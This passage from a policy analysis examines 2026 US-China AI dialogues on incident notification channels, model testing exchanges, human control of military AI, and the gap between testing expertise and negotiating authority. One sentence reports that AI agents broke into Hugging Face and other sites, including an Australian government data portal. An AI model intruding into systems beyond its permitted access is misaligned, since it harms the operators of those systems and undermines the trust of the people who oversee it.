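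Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York in September. On 20 September Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China's commerce ministry called the talks the "first dialogue" on AI and said they took place under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry apparently counts from 2026 and excludes the earlier talks in Geneva.

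Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, a further round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese statements continued to use "artificial intelligence". Neither government's summary mentions testing.

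The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he gave several versions of the rule. In one, reported by Reuters, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" may begin without a human.

The difference would matter to a tester. If an officer orders an attack and an AI system then chooses every target, the second version allows this, but the first seems to forbid it. No official text can settle the question, because according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the field still lacks concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Brookings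 and Tsinghua have worked through such scenarios for years. If a specialist does not know of these scenarios or does not find them concrete enough, they have probably had limited influence outside the group.

A separate round of the dialogue was due a week later. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and their teams were still discussing the agenda and participants. No outcome seems to have been reported by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place or whether officials compared testing methods. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

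### Where Bessent's remark about testing may have come from

The clearest official mention of testing came on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. A year earlier, the committee had published the digital economy agreement, which recommended government talks on interoperable evaluation and testing.

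This is the best circumstantial case that the exchanges influenced testing policy. The idea appeared first in the unofficial agreement, the committee could have passed it on, and an official later repeated it. But the official may have chosen remarks to please the host, in which case the agreement could have affected the speech more than the policy.

But Bessent's phrase, "best practices", is common, and he had used it about AI in May. He did not use the agreement's unusual word, "interoperable". His emphasis on testing before release also matches an American executive order of June 2026. According to Asia Society, the order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. American officials could easily have taken a domestic idea to the talks without reading the agreement.

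### The incident channel

The experts in the military dialogue had worked on a similar problem in their Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise. Their work may have reached officials, but Bessent presented the notification system as an American proposal and did not mention any dialogue.

Recent events justified the proposal. Besides breaking into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents got into other sites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If such agents broke into American or Chinese infrastructure, each government would need a quick way to say that it had not ordered an attack.

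A phone line alone would not be enough, because the exercise showed that a government needs earlier safety records to support a claim that an incident was an accident. A government could make its call more credible by agreeing in advance which test records to keep and which to show.

Earlier hotlines have also failed during crises. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary during the spy-balloon incident of 2023. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, is more hopeful. He told The Straits Times that the new mechanism requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not trust. He would add named contacts, emergency procedures and a common way to classify incidents.

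### What outside experts asked the governments to discuss

MacCarthy and Schonander made the most direct request about testing, proposing that the two sides exchange protocols and red-teaming methods. They opposed using the talks to restrict China's open models, and they wanted chip export controls discussed elsewhere. They also said that agreeing on red lines should wait until the two sides had built some trust. Others were more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, hoped for agreements that would constrain development in both countries.

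At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, experts proposed practical steps for the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to core participants in the US-China Track 2 talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator for a commentary. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reprinted by Wallstreetcn, suggests three subjects for the US-China AI dialogue in November: common categories and grades of risk, the details of incident reporting, and how to connect AI to the two countries' wider exchanges. The reporting details include which incidents count, how soon a country must report them, what it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so.

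The unofficial talks have also covered risk grading, in a 2025 session that Brookings and Tsinghua held on sorting AI risks into levels. If an official text later uses their categories, the link will be fairly easy to recognise. The commentary reflects people's hopes, although the account also reports that someone connected with the Chinese negotiating team expected specific issues to come up in November.

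Three days before the planned round, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

| Proposal | Supporters | Official response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare testing and red-teaming methods | MacCarthy and Schonander | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices, but no exchange is known |
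| Set rules for reporting incidents | Sun, Yuyuan Tantian | Channel agreed in September, without published rules |
| Define and grade serious risks | Yuyuan Tantian | Not in the published summaries |
| Keep chip controls out of the talks | Sun, MacCarthy and Schonander | AI dialogue placed under the trade consultations |
| Discuss developers' duties before release | Abiri | Testing before release mentioned, but no duties |

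The governments have so far taken up broad subjects more readily than working procedures. Placing the dialogue under the trade consultations means that the same senior officials handle tariffs and AI, so a dispute about one can easily affect the other. But it also has an advantage, because Bessent and He meet regularly and can speak for their leaders.

### What former negotiators expect

In 2026, Kimmel asked two groups which subjects an official dialogue could usefully take up. One group was made up of experts who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other of people working on unofficial AI safety talks. Each person rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 on the chance of meaningful progress and on how much that progress would reduce serious risks.

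The former negotiators and the unofficial participants both thought cooperation would be valuable. The former negotiators thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more optimistic about almost every subject and saw the problems as more urgent.

The negotiators' doubts deserve weight because they have seen more official talks fail, though they may also be judging AI by disputes over trade or cyberattacks. The unofficial participants know more about recent technical discussions but have a stake in believing that dialogue works. Nuclear risk may have scored well partly because the two countries had already reached an agreement on it.

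The number of people in each group is unclear, which makes small differences hard to interpret. In a group of ten, one person changing a rating from 2 to 4 raises the average by 0.2. The overall contrast between the groups is more informative than the exact order of the subjects.

Four subjects ranked highest when Kimmel combined the ratings for feasibility and value: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats from AI; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Tests on the first two are difficult to exchange. Both governments want to prevent terrorists from getting help with weapons from AI, but tests of weapons knowledge are among the riskiest to share. Kimmel would start with exchanges of information that take little effort, which could cover the threats and general procedures without the test questions.

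He also suggests that both governments ask for public comments before the talks, as Washington did before setting up a trade board with China. Companies and testing groups could then tell negotiators which work needs the other government's help and which practices they would endorse. The comments would also leave a dated public record of who proposed what, which most unofficial dialogues do not leave.

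### Who could negotiate about tests

Asia Society argues that even willing governments would struggle, because the people who can test models and the people who can commit their country work in different places. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

On the American side, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot block a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. The Treasury, which leads the talks, has access to the president but only a small staff to coordinate the other agencies. The National Security Agency has both technical skill and influence,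 but an intelligence agency would be an awkward first partner for China.

U.S. expertise on nuclear risks lies with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories, which have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting since April 2024. China divides responsibility among regulators, several ministries, the security services, the armed forces and technical networks such as CnAISDA. None of them clearly has the authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

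Secrecy adds to the problem. The June executive order sets up a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models need special attention. American delegates could tell their Chinese counterparts that a threshold exists, but probably could not reveal the score or the tasks. A team from CAISI could discuss the method in general terms, but would need permission from security agencies to say more.

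Asia Society thinks this problem may hold back the talks sooner than mistrust does. The argument is persuasive for testing but fits the nuclear agreement less well, because two presidents could promise human control without anyone measuring anything. The American and Soviet governments also managed without a single permanent body in 1988, when their diplomats and technicians worked together on one narrow measurement. But the weapons laboratories belonged to the state, while most of the best AI testers today work for private companies or depend on them for access.

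A delegation with a narrow task might be enough for a first exchange. Asia Society expects a looser arrangement to develop over one or two years, in which technical experts compare evaluations in one channel and political officials oversee them in another.

### Whether talking replaces acting

Critics of the talks, whose case Kimmel sets out, think China gains from discussions that produce no results, because long negotiations preserve the status quo while allowing Beijing to look responsible. American leaders can also be tempted by an AI dialogue, since it gives them something to announce after a difficult summit. The critics point to slow enforcement of earlier promises on trade and cyberattacks. In 2015, for example, the two countries agreed not to steal commercial secrets for the benefit of their companies, but the wording depended on "intent", and neither trusted the other to judge it.

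Kimmel accepts much of this. He would leave export controls to the economic talks and counter Chinese censorship by other means, which still leaves risks that both countries want to reduce. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) presents a more self-interested argument from former American officials, who say the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities. This is a good answer to the complaint that only China benefits, but it also gives Chinese delegates a reason to say less.

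So far, the talks do not seem to have paused domestic policy in either country, though either government might have done more without them. The White House issued its executive order on model testing the month after the Beijing summit. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China released a new safety framework in September and has begun drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents.

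The charge that dialogue changes little is harder to answer. China Focus reports that US-China cooperation on AI governance research intensified while the second Trump administration was moving towards deregulation. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. More contact between experts does not guarantee more cautious policy. The Singaporean researcher Manoj Harjani also told The Straits Times that the proposed alert system would do little to reduce competition and did not include the companies that own the models.

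### China and Britain

The Chinese and British governments also held their first AI dialogue in 2025, where they discussed AI development and governance, according to AI Safety in China. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and is part of a government ministry, which gave Britain an advantage that Asia Society finds missing in Washington and Beijing.

Chinese and British experts had also met unofficially, beginning with the first IDAIS meeting near Oxford, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the British institute's software. These contacts could have helped prepare the official meeting, but of the four kinds of evidence, only the order of events supports this. The 2023 summit in Britain, which Chinese officials attended, explains the later talks at least as well. There is also no sign that the governments compared tests, though one of them had the staff to do it.
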